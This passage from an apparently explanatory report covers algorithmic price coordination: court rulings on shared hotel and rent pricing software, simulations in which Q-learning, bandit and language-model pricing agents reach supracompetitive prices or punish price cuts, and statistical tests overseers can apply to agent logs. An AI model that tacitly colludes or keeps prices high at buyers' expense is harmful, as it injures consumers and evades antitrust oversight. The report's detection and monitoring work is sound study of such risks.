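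The guests' most important allegation was that Cendyn's algorithm pooled the hotels' private data. They said each hotel sent Cendyn its current, non-public prices and occupancy, and the algorithm analyzed these together with the same data from competitors to recommend a price to each hotel. Each hotel allegedly knew this and knew that the others knew it. The trial judge had found no allegation of pooling, but the appeals court pointed to several paragraphs of the complaint that alleged it. The appeals court also thought it unreasonable to expect the guests to explain how proprietary software worked before they had access to Cendyn's records.

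The Third Circuit held that exchanging such data is not automatically illegal but can support an inference of agreement, because companies rarely have a good reason to let competitors benefit from their sensitive information. It cited Kovacic and colleagues, who list the passing of private information between competitors as a super plus factor. The evidence here is somewhat weaker than their example of a company that knows the details of a competitor's recent sales, because a hotel that receives a price calculated from everyone's bookings has not seen anyone else's bookings. The alleged mutual knowledge makes up for some of this weakness, since it resembles what the distributors learned from the names on Interstate's letter.

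The guests also alleged that the hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations. They said Cendyn told the hotels to override a price only for "need and extreme circumstances" and scored each hotel on how often it overrode prices. The hotels replied that they kept the final say over their prices. The court answered that companies fix prices when they agree on them, even if they do not always stick to the agreement, and that 90% compliance supported an inference that the hotels had agreed. It added that the claim might well have failed if the hotels had routinely charged other prices.

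The 90% figure is probably weaker evidence than the court thought. In the Las Vegas complaint, the same figure comes from Cendyn's marketing, which described how often hotels in general accept GuestRev's recommendations. Most of Cendyn's customers are in different places and do not compete with each other. If hotels with nobody to collude with also accept 90% of recommendations, this plus factor has a strength of about 1 and hardly changes the probability of an agreement.

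The hotels' best argument that they had not acted in parallel was that they had started using Rainmaker's products at different times between 2004 and 2018. The court replied that the alleged parallel conduct was that from mid-2018 they all kept letting the software set their prices, while their prices and occupancy moved together. The guests did not claim that the conspiracy began when each hotel bought the software. The court also reasoned that software could become a means of collusion later, as it improved and more competitors supplied data. This reasoning answers the hotels' objection but does not strengthen the guests' case.

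The guests cited as economic evidence that room rates rose while occupancy fell. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy allegedly fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. A casino-hotel has an unusually strong reason to fill its rooms, because its guests gamble. Gambling brought in about 55% of the Atlantic City industry's revenue in 2019, and rooms only about 19%. The court therefore expected a hotel with emptying rooms to cut its prices, unless it knew that its competitors would not undercut it. The court could think of no explanation for the higher rates other than collusion.

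But there is at least one other explanation. Casino-hotels had long kept rooms cheap, and the software may have shown each of them that it could earn more by renting fewer rooms at higher prices. The Las Vegas guests had complained of this shift, and Bea replied that companies normally try to maximize profit. Hotels that use the software but have no competitor using it would be a useful comparison. If they also raised prices as their rooms emptied, the pattern in Atlantic City would be weak evidence of an agreement. The pattern also did not hold at Hard Rock, which opened in 2018. Its prices showed no clear trend, and its occupancy mostly rose.

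As evidence of motive, the guests pointed to the hotels' high debts and years of weak cash flow after the 2008 recession, in a market with few sellers and high barriers to entry. The court accepted that in such a market, motive and conduct against self-interest may show only conscious parallelism, but it gave them more weight here because of the hotels' interest in attracting gamblers. It also relied on signs of a traditional conspiracy, including the data exchange and allegations that a Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" and that the company had led discussions, with the hotels' staff present, about how to avoid price wars. A shared algorithm cannot explain why competitors would attend such discussions, even if it can explain their similar prices.

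The Third Circuit made no finding about how the software works, and noted that the guests will have to meet a higher standard as the case goes on.

### How far the two rulings conflict

According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the rulings are largely compatible because the guests alleged different things. The cases did differ on pooled data and on the rim, the alleged agreement among the hotels themselves, which the Las Vegas guests had given up on. The firm also contrasts the high acceptance rate in Atlantic City with the optional recommendations in Las Vegas, but this difference is smaller than it looks because both complaints alleged 90% acceptance and a need for permission to override. The hotels in both cities had also adopted the software over many years. If Cendyn's records show that GuestRev never pooled its customers' data, the Atlantic City case will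 look much more like the Las Vegas case, which failed.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center that often argues against expanding antitrust liability, had urged the Third Circuit to uphold the dismissal. Its brief argued that the guests had not alleged that one hotel's confidential data was used to set another's prices. It also argued that only their location distinguished the Atlantic City hotels from the software's other subscribers, of whom the guests counted tens of thousands. If using the software were enough to imply a conspiracy, the brief argued, a vendor could safely serve only one customer in each area. ICLE asked whether gas stations using the same spreadsheet formulas, or manufacturers using the same forecasting software, would also be breaking the law.

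The court agreed that using the same software is not enough, but distinguished these examples because nobody in them pools private data or expects competitors to follow the resulting price. ICLE's point about the other subscribers is still good, because their behavior shows what customers do when they have no reason to collude.

ICLE was less convincing when it argued that any attempt at coordination would fail because each hotel could override a high price and take its competitors' guests. Members of every cartel are tempted to undercut each other, yet some cartels last for years. ICLE was right, though, that the guests had provided yearly average prices for each hotel but no room rates for particular dates, so their data could not show whether the hotels' prices matched from day to day.

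### Sethi's case for treating algorithmic coordination as agreement

The judges in *Gibson* held that competitors may knowingly choose the same pricing software as long as they do not agree with one another to do so. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that this rule draws the line in the wrong place for algorithms. Sethi uses "algorithmic tacit collusion" to mean prices that rise above the competitive level because algorithms take one another into account, without an express agreement. Most of this is tacit coordination as defined earlier. Sethi thinks courts should call it a "tacit agreement", which the Sherman Act forbids.

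Courts tolerate conscious parallelism because matching prices are ambiguous evidence and no remedy seems workable. Sethi argues that neither reason applies to an algorithm. Experts can read its code or run it in a simulated market to see whether it punishes price cuts, and a court can ban the feature responsible without controlling prices or hiding them from the public. Sethi recommends a statistical test by the economist Joseph Harrington for software that several competitors share. The test checks whether the software's users charge more as more of the market adopts it.

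Sethi also disputes the importance of pooled data. A vendor that serves competing hotels has a conflict of interest, because if its advice starts a price war between two customers, both earn less and have less reason to keep paying for it. Its software could raise the recommended price slightly for every customer at once, use each hotel's own bookings to check whether that hotel's profit rose, and repeat until profits stopped rising. No hotel's private data would affect another's recommendation, but the increases would hold because competitors were getting them at the same time. A vendor could instead pool everyone's data and use it only to help each customer compete. In Sethi's view, the harm comes from software that aims to maximize its customers' combined profit.

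This is a good reason not to treat the absence of pooling as proof of innocence. But pooling is still evidence of conspiracy if it is more common when companies conspire.

Sethi acknowledges that a vendor could push up its customers' prices without their knowledge. This case is harder because each hotel would only be following advice it believed was good for it. The hotels' choices would be convergence, even though the vendor's software was coordinating their prices. Sethi would still call this an agreement, on the grounds that antitrust law should look at economic effects rather than intentions. The Third Circuit did not go that far, since it relied on the allegation that the hotels knew what they were taking part in. An overseer can avoid the dispute over the word "agreement" by looking for coordination in the vendor's software instead of in its users' decisions.

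Sethi would apply the same reasoning to companies that each run their own software. The Federal Trade Commission alleges that an Amazon algorithm called Project Nessie predicted whether other online stores would follow a price increase, raised Amazon's price if they probably would follow, and reversed the increase if they did not. The judge let the claim go ahead but treated Nessie as the conduct of one company, which only the broader Federal Trade Commission Act could cover.

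### Where the RealPage litigation stands

The largest dispute over shared pricing software concerns RealPage, whose programs recommend rents to landlords across the United States. The Justice Department alleged that one of these programs drew on private data about more than eleven million homes, including renewal offers and expected vacancies. Renters sued RealPage and many landlords, and in December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee refused to dismiss their main case. According to Sethi, the judge considered the data sharing the most persuasive evidence of an agreement. Each landlord had supplied private data knowing that its competitors would do the same and that RealPage would use all of it to recommend rents to them. But the judge declined to treat the arrangement as automatically illegal price fixing, partly because courts had little experience with it.

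That case has ended without a decision on whether the landlords conspired. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reported on November 3 that a federal court had approved the settlement. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, puts the fund at $359,925,000. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing but have agreed to change their business practices. The size of the fund is poor evidence that they conspired, since an innocent company may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

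RealPage had settled separately with the Justice Department in November 2025, accepting limits on how its software uses competitors' non-public data. Sethi objects that software could obey these limits and still aim for the landlords' highest combined profit. A group of states has argued in a North Carolina federal court that the deal does not end their own case, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Trial courts remain divided in other cases. Arnold & Porter cite a 2024 ruling that let renters pursue a claim of automatically illegal price fixing against users of Yardi's rent software, and a March 2026 ruling that dismissed a case against the travel technology company Amadeus.

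### What carries over to a shared base model

Two companies whose agents run on the same base model are in much the same position as the hotels that bought the same market research. They chose the same supplier, whose product may lead them to the same decision without either considering the other. Both appeals courts would want more evidence than this before inferring an agreement, and an overseer should too.

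Agents can share a base model without pooling their users' current private data. An agent working for one hotel normally receives only its own prompt and whatever its tools return, so it has no access to the number of rooms a competitor has left tonight. Private data could still pass between agents if they share a memory, a database or a message board, or if a vendor adds a service that combines its customers' records. An overseer should trace whether one agent's current private information can reach another agent or the system that chooses its actions. If it can, sharing a model does not explain why someone set up that connection.

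The vendor's incentives usually differ as well. Cendyn's customers include hotels that compete with each other, so it might gain from keeping their prices high. A company that sells a general-purpose model to many industries has much less to gain from expensive hotel rooms in one city. But a smaller company could build a pricing service on that model and instruct every agent to maximize its customers' combined profit. The agents would then have a common goal even if they shared no data. An overseer who checked only for shared data, and not the agents' instructions, would miss this.

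Timing is even harder to interpret with AI agents than with hotels. The Third Circuit saw a sudden, simultaneous change in the hotels' behavior as a sign of collusion. When a developer updates a base model, thousands of unconnected agents may change their behavior on the same day. Before treating such a change as evidence of coordination, an overseer should check the update's release date and whether agents doing unrelated work also changed.

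## Theory and simulation: learning algorithms that raise prices without contact

Sethi proposed running pricing software in a simulated market to see whether it punishes price cuts. That test would miss software that keeps prices high in some other way. In simulations, learning algorithms often reach *supracompetitive* prices, which are higher than competition without coordination would produce, both with and without anything that looks like punishment.

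### Q-learning and the forced price cut

Most later work responds to a simulation by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Its sellers are programs that use *Q-learning*, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation it might face and a column for every price it can charge. The number in a cell, called Q, estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program updates the one cell it has just used:

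new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. At first the program picks prices at random. Over time it does so less often, and instead charges the price with the highest Q in the current row.

In the basic version, two sellers with a unit cost of 1 simultaneously choose from 15 prices. Competing sellers would each charge about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. The "situation" is the pair of prices from the previous period, so each table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The programs exchange no messages and start with no information about demand. Calvano and colleagues ran each session until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which typically took several hundred thousand periods or more.

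Profits ended up 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the learning settings. In the main experiment the figure was 85%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

Calvano and colleagues call high prices collusion only when they rest on a *reward-punishment scheme*, a strategy of answering a rival's price cut with a temporary cut and then returning to the high price. Sellers that keep prices high because they have not learned that undercutting would be profitable are not colluding in this sense. To tell the two apart, they used a *forced-deviation test*. Once the programs' strategies had settled, the researchers made one program cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period, and then let both follow their learned strategies again.

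When one program was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped to about 1.54. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut lost more in later profits than it gained from the cut. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot respond to a cut, earned only slightly more than competitive profits.

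Because the researchers caused the price cut themselves, a change in costs or demand cannot explain the response. One program's price depended on what the other had charged, which rules out convergence. The drop is weaker evidence of a reward-punishment scheme than it looks, because competitors also respond to price cuts. Under the model's demand formula, a seller that cared only about the next period's profit would have dropped its price to about 1.53. It would not have raised its price back to 1.78 afterwards, so the case for such a scheme depends heavily on that later increase.

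### Whether the response deters undercutting

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) examined the return. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same market, switched learning off and repeated the forced cut. The original pattern reappeared in nearly every pair. They then forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the other program dropped its price to about 1.51 on average, then returned as before. A short-sighted competitor would have charged about 1.66. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same response to price rises.

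This happens mechanically, because with learning off, each of the 225 situations always leads to the same next one. In 914 pairs, every starting point eventually led to the same prices or the same repeating cycle of prices, so the programs would have returned to them after any disturbance. Even pairs with randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though they took about 14 periods instead of five.

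Answering every departure with a price cut is odd, but it could still deter undercutting if a rival can't profit by departing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a one-period cut usually loses money. But they calculated that the best long-run plan against each partner's fixed strategy would earn 17.5% more on average than the program's actual behavior. For five pairs trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original study, the gain was 10.4%. The programs missed these gains because they stopped experimenting too early. Calvano and colleagues had reported forgone profits of only about 0.2%, apparently because their measure checked one price change at a time.

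The programs had also learned habits that worked only with the partner they had trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar collapse when they swapped partners, followed by a partial recovery as the programs kept learning.

Some researchers still accept the original interpretation. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats the learned strategies as an implicit code of punishments, but the evidence it cites is the 2020 experiment. Such programs can carry out real punishment schemes, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote some by hand into the same kind of table. Their audit shows that Q-learning in this market did not reliably find them. The high prices still don't count as convergence, because each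 program set its price based on the other's.

### Learners with no information about a rival

In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) removed even that. Their programs are *bandit* algorithms, named after slot machines, which record the average profit from each action and use those averages to choose the next one. They receive no information about the competitor's prices, or even that there is a competitor. Two of them repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by undercutting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both undercut. These profits fit the description:

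| Seller's own price | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.6 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0.3 |

Suppose both sellers run the same deterministic algorithm, which always makes the same choice from the same record. Both start with empty records, so they choose the same price and earn the same profit. Their records therefore stay identical, and they choose the same price as each other in every later round. Each program tries both prices, but it only ever earns 0.6 from the high price and 0.3 from the low one. Neither program ever undercuts the other, so neither records the profit of 1 that undercutting would earn, and both come to favor the high price.

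The same reasoning covers cases where the programs match only some of the time. Let β be the profit when both charge high and γ the profit when both charge low. Let m_H be the share of a seller's high-price rounds in which the rival also charged high, and m_L the share of its low-price rounds in which the rival also charged low. The high price then has the better average record when:

β × m_H + (1 − γ) × m_L > 1

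With perfect matching and the profits above, the left side is 1.3. If each seller instead chose its price by tossing a coin, the left side would be 0.65, and the low price would look better. Douglas and colleagues prove that when the sellers' choices are not positively correlated, the low price looks better for any β and γ.

The outcome depends on which price the sellers match at, not only on how often they match. For example, two histories of 12 rounds might each contain ten matches and two rounds of undercutting, one by each seller. If all ten matches are at the high price, the low price has an average payoff of 1 and looks better. If five are at each price, the low price averages 0.42 and the high price 0.5, so the high price looks better. Early price competition can therefore push these programs toward high prices later, because it lowers the average payoff they record for the low price.

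How the programs explore determines where they end up in the long run:

| Type of algorithm | Example | Do both come to favor the high price? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical and deterministic | Upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a bonus to prices it has seldom tried | Always |
| Random at first, then settling on one price | Trying prices at random for a fixed time and then keeping the better one | Sometimes |
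| Permanently random | Epsilon-greedy, which picks at random in a fixed share of rounds | Never, if both settle into stable habits |

In the "sometimes" group, the outcome depends heavily on how the programs explore. Programs that explore for a single round and then commit reach the high price a quarter of the time, and that probability shrinks exponentially as the exploration period gets longer. If the programs instead gradually reduce how often they choose prices at random, both are likely to settle on the high price when matching low prices would earn them less than about a quarter of what matching high prices would.

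UCB programs always end at the high price only under laboratory conditions. When Douglas and colleagues gave two programs different exploration settings, 41% of 73,000 simulated games ended at the high price. When one program started up to 99 rounds before the other, 38% did. In a more realistic market with 100 possible prices, identical UCB programs rose to the maximum price when profits were free of noise, but charged less when demand varied randomly. Agents that share a base model will rarely act in perfect lockstep, although a shared random seed and identical inputs could bring them close.

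This is convergence with a harmful result, since the rival affects each program only through that program's own profits. Douglas and colleagues point out that their model leaves out the usual plus factors, including conduct against self-interest. An outside observer who knew the profits in the table might still see conduct against self-interest, because each seller passes up an easy gain from undercutting. But the high price is the best choice according to each program's own records.

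### Spontaneous coupling

Independent programs can also start moving their prices together without being identical or deterministic. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies Q-learning programs that keep one estimate for each price and no memory of past prices. In one example, two sellers with no costs can each charge 2 or 0.5. If both charge 2, each earns 1. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. If both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625.

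When both sellers charge 2, they occasionally experiment with 0.5. These experiments earn high profits, so the estimate for the low price rises until one seller switches to it. The other seller's profit at the high price collapses, and it soon switches too. Now both earn only 0.625, and their estimates for the low price fall. They rarely charge 2, so their estimates for it barely change and still largely reflect the period when both charged it. The high price soon looks better again, and both return to it at about the same time.

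Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*, because the programs' estimation errors become linked even though the programs experiment independently. They count it as collusion, but economists who require a reward-punishment scheme do not. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) uses the term "spurious" collusion for high prices among programs with no memory. The cycle would look like punishment on a price chart, because one seller cuts its price, the other follows, and both prices recover. Banchio and Mantegazza describe the outcomes as indistinguishable from those of a market in which sellers with imperfect information about one another punish price cuts.

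More experimentation breaks the link. In a simplified game, where each player invests $2 in a shared pool that grows by a factor g, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that coupling can last only if the share of random choices is below:

1 − √((2 − g) / g)

For g = 1.8 this is about 67%, far above the 10% or less that researchers commonly use. The proof assumes that both programs start with the same estimates, but coupling also appeared in simulations without that assumption.

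This seems to contradict the finding that permanently random bandits never settle on the high price. The difference probably comes from how the programs weight past experience. The bandits average over their whole history, so a few chance runs of matching prices eventually have little effect. Q-learning with a fixed learning rate gives more weight to recent experience and updates the estimate for a rarely used price very slowly. Coupling disappears if the program updates both estimates in every period, using what the other price would have earned.

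That remedy conflicts with hiding competitors' prices from an agent, which suits other cases because it would stop the agent from punishing price cuts. An agent usually needs to know those prices, or at least the state of demand, to work out what a different price would have earned. Hiding competitors' prices could therefore make coupling more likely.

### High prices without threats or mistakes

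*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can stay high without punishment or statistical mistakes. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) traces high prices in simulations either to learned tit-for-tat, which is a form of punishment, or to statistical mistakes, such as failing to notice profitable price cuts. Companies might soon replace software that makes such mistakes, but prices could stay high even then.

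Arunachaleswaran and colleagues model a market in which an established seller uses a *no-regret* algorithm, which in the long run earns on average at least as much as any single fixed price would have earned against the same competitor. A newcomer then chooses how to price, and may ignore the established seller and draw its prices at random from a fixed distribution. The researchers prove that if the newcomer does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn a fixed fraction of monopoly revenue.

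For example, suppose that costs are zero, buyers choose the cheaper seller, and the monopoly price is 1. The newcomer draws prices between 0.37 and 1 so that its chance of charging at least p is 0.37/p. The established seller then earns about 0.37 a round from any price in that range, because a higher price sells proportionally less often. A slight adjustment to the draw makes a price just under 1 the established seller's best choice. The newcomer undercuts that price 63% of the time and also earns about 0.37 a round on average. Buyers pay about 0.74 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero.

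Neither seller threatens the other, and the established one chooses its best price given how the newcomer behaves. With a stricter type of no-regret algorithm, the two strategies can form an equilibrium, so that neither seller would gain by changing its software. Some proposals would regulate pricing software by measuring its regret, but one seller passing such a test does not guarantee low prices.

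The established seller's algorithm responds to the long-run pattern of the newcomer's prices, so a single forced price cut would hardly affect it.

### A language model with a hidden preference

Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, apply similar reasoning to two sellers who ask the same language model what to charge. In each round the model is in either a high-price or a low-price mode, which the sellers cannot observe. The probability of the high-price mode, θ, represents the model's hidden preference. Each seller's recommendation matches the mode with probability ρ, which Cao and Hu call *output fidelity*, and a mismatch for one seller is independent of a mismatch for the other. The chance that both receive a high recommendation is:

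θρ² + (1 − θ)(1 − ρ)²

The sellers always follow the advice, and the developer periodically retrains the model on both sellers' results. θ rises if high recommendations have earned more on average than low ones, and falls otherwise.

In one of Cao and Hu's examples, each seller earns 3 if both charge high and 2 if both charge low. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other 1.5, so each seller earns more by charging low, whatever the other does. If θ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.85, a seller with a high recommendation has a competitor with the same recommendation 74.5% of the time and earns 2.62 on average. A seller with a low recommendation averages only 2.38, because its competitor is usually charging low as well. Retraining on these pooled results therefore strengthens the preference for high prices, even though a seller that ignored its high recommendation and charged low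 would have earned 3.12 on average. As with the identical bandits, the training data contain too few cases of one seller undercutting the other to show that undercutting is profitable.

In this example θ climbs to about 0.85 and stays there. It stops short of 1 because, when nearly all recommendations are high, a seller with a rare low one usually undercuts its competitor and does very well. High prices can last only if output fidelity is above a threshold, where r is half the profit each seller earns when both charge high:

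ρ_c = (1 + √((2 − r) / r)) / 2

Here r is 1.5 and the threshold for ρ is about 0.79. If ρ is below the threshold, the model ends up recommending low prices whatever its initial preference. At higher values, the outcome depends on where θ starts. With ρ at 0.85, for example, a model that begins with θ below about 0.15 still ends at low prices. Retraining on larger batches of results also favors high prices in this example, because it averages out random variation that might have pushed θ below that level. In sets of 20 simulated runs, 15% ended at high prices when the developer retrained after every round, and all did when it retrained after every 64 rounds.

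Cao and Hu warn that sellers who set the temperature near zero to get consistent advice increase output fidelity and therefore the risk. They also suggest that their model explains why language models in pricing experiments reach high prices much faster than Q-learning programs. But their model depends on the strong assumption that the mode changes from round to round and affects both sellers at once. If two copies with the same weights and prompt each make an independent random draw, a seller cannot infer from a high recommendation what the other received in that round. The copies may match often, but low recommendations would still earn more on average, and retraining would push prices down. Cao and Hu's result requires something that varies over time and moves both recommendations together, such as news that the language model interprets the same way for both sellers. That is plausible,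 but their paper is theoretical and does not measure it in a real language model.

A developer would also need to know how much the sellers earned. Cao and Hu note that several AI companies train on customers' conversations by default, and argue that a seller's continued use of the advice could indicate success even without profit figures. Continued use is a much weaker signal than the one in their equations. A specialized pricing service that records its customers' sales fits the model better than a general-purpose chatbot. Such a service could avoid the problem by occasionally changing one seller's price at random and learning from the result.

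### What a punishment pattern proves

If an experimenter forces one agent to cut its price and another agent cuts its price in response, that is good evidence against convergence but not evidence of an agreement. It also doesn't show that undercutting is unprofitable, unless the experimenter looks for more profitable ways to undercut than the one tested.

Market records are weaker evidence than a forced price cut because nobody controlled what started the drop. Two sellers might both lower their prices when costs fall and raise them when costs rise again, and spontaneous coupling produces a similar pattern. An overseer who finds a drop and recovery should first check whether costs, demand or a shared input changed at the same time.

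A built-in reaction rule could also look like punishment. Suppose one hotel charges $200, and another uses off-the-shelf software that matches its cheapest competitor. If an experimenter forces the first hotel down to $180 for a day, the second follows the next day and returns to $200 the day after. The software has learned nothing about keeping prices high and would do the same in any market. A language model could behave this way because it was prompted to match competitors, or because matching is common advice in the business writing it was trained on.

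Forcing a competitor's price up helps to tell these apart. The matching software would raise its price too, whereas most of the Q-learning programs cut theirs. Changing partners also helps, because a built-in rule stays with the agent, whereas the Q-learning programs' learned strategies worked only with the partner they had trained with. The new partner should be a simple script or an agent on a different base model, because another copy of the same model might have the same rule, and the pair would then behave as before.

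A price-matching rule can keep prices high even if no one chose it for that purpose, because a competitor gains little from a price cut that others immediately match. An overseer may therefore want to change the rule without accusing anyone of coordinating. The agent's instructions and the operator's records are better evidence of whether someone chose the rule to keep prices high than the agent's prices are.

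A lack of punishment is weaker evidence than punishment, because agents that keep to an agreement may never undercut one another and so have nothing to punish. A lack of response to a forced price cut is more informative, provided the experimenter has switched learning off. With learning on, even a bandit that cannot see its competitor may lower its price after the cut because its own profits have fallen. If there is still no response with learning off, the agents are probably not sustaining their prices by reacting to each other's latest moves. They could still be identical learners, coupled learners, or users of the same model, which tends to set high prices. They could also have agreed on a price in messages without planning how to respond to a cheat.

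## Statistical tests on recorded behaviour

An overseer who cannot run experiments usually has only a log of what each agent did and when, and the log may be incomplete. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, points out that no single company's records can show whether agents herd or collude. Antitrust economists face similar limits, since an investigation may begin with only a public list of bids. They have developed tests for patterns that competing firms would be unlikely to produce.

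### Two tests for rigged bids

Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, studied auctions in which firms submit sealed bids for a public contract and the lowest bid wins. In their model, a firm's cost depends partly on facts its competitors also know, such as its distance from the site, and partly on private information. If the firms compete, their bids should have two properties.

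One test is for *conditional independence*. Once an economist has accounted for the public facts, one competing firm's bid should give no information about another's. Bids may all be high for a remote site, but the amounts by which they differ from what the public facts predict should be unrelated. Cartels often break this pattern because the members choose a winner and the others submit deliberately high "phantom" bids, so their bids move together.

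The other is *exchangeability*. A firm's bid should depend on its competitors' costs, but not on who they are. If two firms swapped locations and everything else that affects their costs, they should also swap bidding behavior. Cartel members fail this test if they bid less aggressively against one another than against outsiders with the same costs.

In the simplest version, an economist estimates this equation from many contracts:

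bidᵢ = β₀ + βᵢ × (distance of firm i) + Σⱼ ηᵢⱼ × (distance of competitor j) + εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the part of the bid that distance does not explain. Conditional independence means that εᵢ and εⱼ are uncorrelated across contracts. Exchangeability means that β is the same for every firm and η is the same for every pair.

Bajari and Ye applied the tests to 495 contracts for seal coating, a road treatment of oil and crushed rock, in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. Most firms passed. Two pairs of firms failed at least one test. Both pairs included Astech, the largest firm in the market, whose owner had received a prison sentence for bid rigging in the 1980s. The other firm in one pair was McLaughlin & Schulz, whose owner had paid a fine for rigging bids with Astech.

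Bajari and Ye treated the failed tests as a reason to investigate further and did not conclude that the firms were still colluding. They asked two experienced seal-coat contractors what profit margins were realistic. If either pair had been colluding, the bids implied margins far above what the contractors thought plausible, and they calculated a probability of competition close to 1.

Passing the tests proves even less than failing them. If every firm worked out its competitive bid and then added 10%, the bids would pass both tests. Bajari and Ye also prove that when the public facts are the same for every contract, the bids fit competition just as well as they fit a cartel that leaves some firms out. A long log of AI agents doing identical tasks may therefore be less useful than a short one in which the agents' circumstances vary.

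### Why copies of one model fail the independence test

Suppose two road-repair firms use agents built on the same base model, and the agents never communicate. The model overestimates the cost of some jobs and underestimates others, and both copies misjudge the same jobs in the same way. The unexplained part of each bid is then m + e, where m is the model's error on that job and e is the agent's own random variation. The correlation between the two agents' unexplained parts is:

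σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₑ)

where σₘ and σₑ are the standard deviations of m and e. If these are $3,000 and $4,000, the correlation is 0.36. Over 100 contracts, independent bidders would rarely show a correlation above 0.2, so this pair would clearly fail.

The correlation arises because the error changes from contract to contract. If the model bid $3,000 too high every time, the constant β₀ would absorb the excess. Economists often deal with unrecorded features of a contract by giving each contract its own constant, which removes anything that raises all the bids equally. That would work here if every bidder used the same model, but if only some do, their shared errors remain in the data and make them look like a cartel.

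Copies of a model that sample their outputs separately produce bids that are independent, given the same weights, prompt and inputs. An overseer with access to the model can therefore run it many times on each job and subtract its average bid from the logged bids. Any correlation that remains needs an explanation other than the shared weights, prompt and inputs. Someone who sees only the bids cannot run this test.

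Shared documents alone can produce a sizable correlation. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, researchers ran trading agents on past cryptocurrency prices, with no communication between them, and varied how many of their retrieved documents were the same. The average correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 with no shared documents to 0.41 when all were shared. Begin (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, attributes much of the correlation among forecasting models to post-training on preferences between answers. Mixing different models lowered the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40. By the formula given earlier for AI judges, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones at a correlation of 0.68 and 2.2 at 0.40.

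The exchangeability test works better when agents share weights. Shared weights make copies behave alike, but they do not explain why an agent would compete less hard against a copy than against another competitor charging the same price. To do that, the agent has to know or guess something about who it is facing. An overseer should compare agents on the same model, because agents on different models may respond differently to distance or price without coordinating. The competitors must also be similar in other ways. If the copies all work in remote areas, for example, they may compete less hard with each other only because of their location.

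### Counting matches against the right baseline

Many logs record choices instead of prices, and then the simplest evidence is a count of matches. Suppose an overseer looks at 200 separate pairs of agents, each facing a choice between ten options, and finds that 90 pairs matched. If n pairs are independent and each matches with probability p, the expected number of matches is np and the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). The conclusion depends heavily on p:

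| Match rate without coordination | Expected matches | Standard deviation | 60 matches | 90 matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (random choice) | 20 | 4.2 | 9.4 standard deviations above | 16.5 above |
| 30% (same model) | 60 | 6.5 | Exactly as expected | 4.6 above |

If copies of a model match 30% of the time when they choose independently, 60 matches among 200 pairs is the expected number. An overseer who used the 10% rate for random choice would accuse the agents of coordinating when they had done nothing unusual. Ninety matches would still be far too many to attribute to chance. If coordinating pairs always match and the others match 30% of the time, about 43 coordinating pairs would account for the 90 matches.

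The figure of 4.6 standard deviations depends on knowing the baseline precisely. If the overseer estimated the 30% by running only 100 pairs of copies separately, the uncertainty in that estimate reduces the gap to about 2.5 standard errors. If the agents ran at a lower temperature than the test copies and their true baseline was 40%, 90 matches would be only 1.4 standard deviations above the expected 80.

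The calculation also treats the 200 pairs as independent. That is doubtful when the same agents appear in many pairs (21 agents form 210 pairs) or when one piece of news reaches all of them. If r is the correlation between one pair matching and another pair matching, the variance for n pairs grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. With 200 pairs, an r of 0.02 reduces the result from 4.6 standard deviations to 2.1, and an r of 0.05 reduces it to 1.4, though either correlation would be too small to notice in any two pairs.

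Baselines also change with the situation. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes a test in which three models each held 300 shares and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. With no news headline, GPT-5.6-luna never traded. DeepSeek-v4-flash sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% in five minutes and its position was losing money. At that rate, two independent DeepSeek agents would both sell 79% of the time. An overseer who used a baseline averaged over quiet days would mistake their joint sale for coordination.

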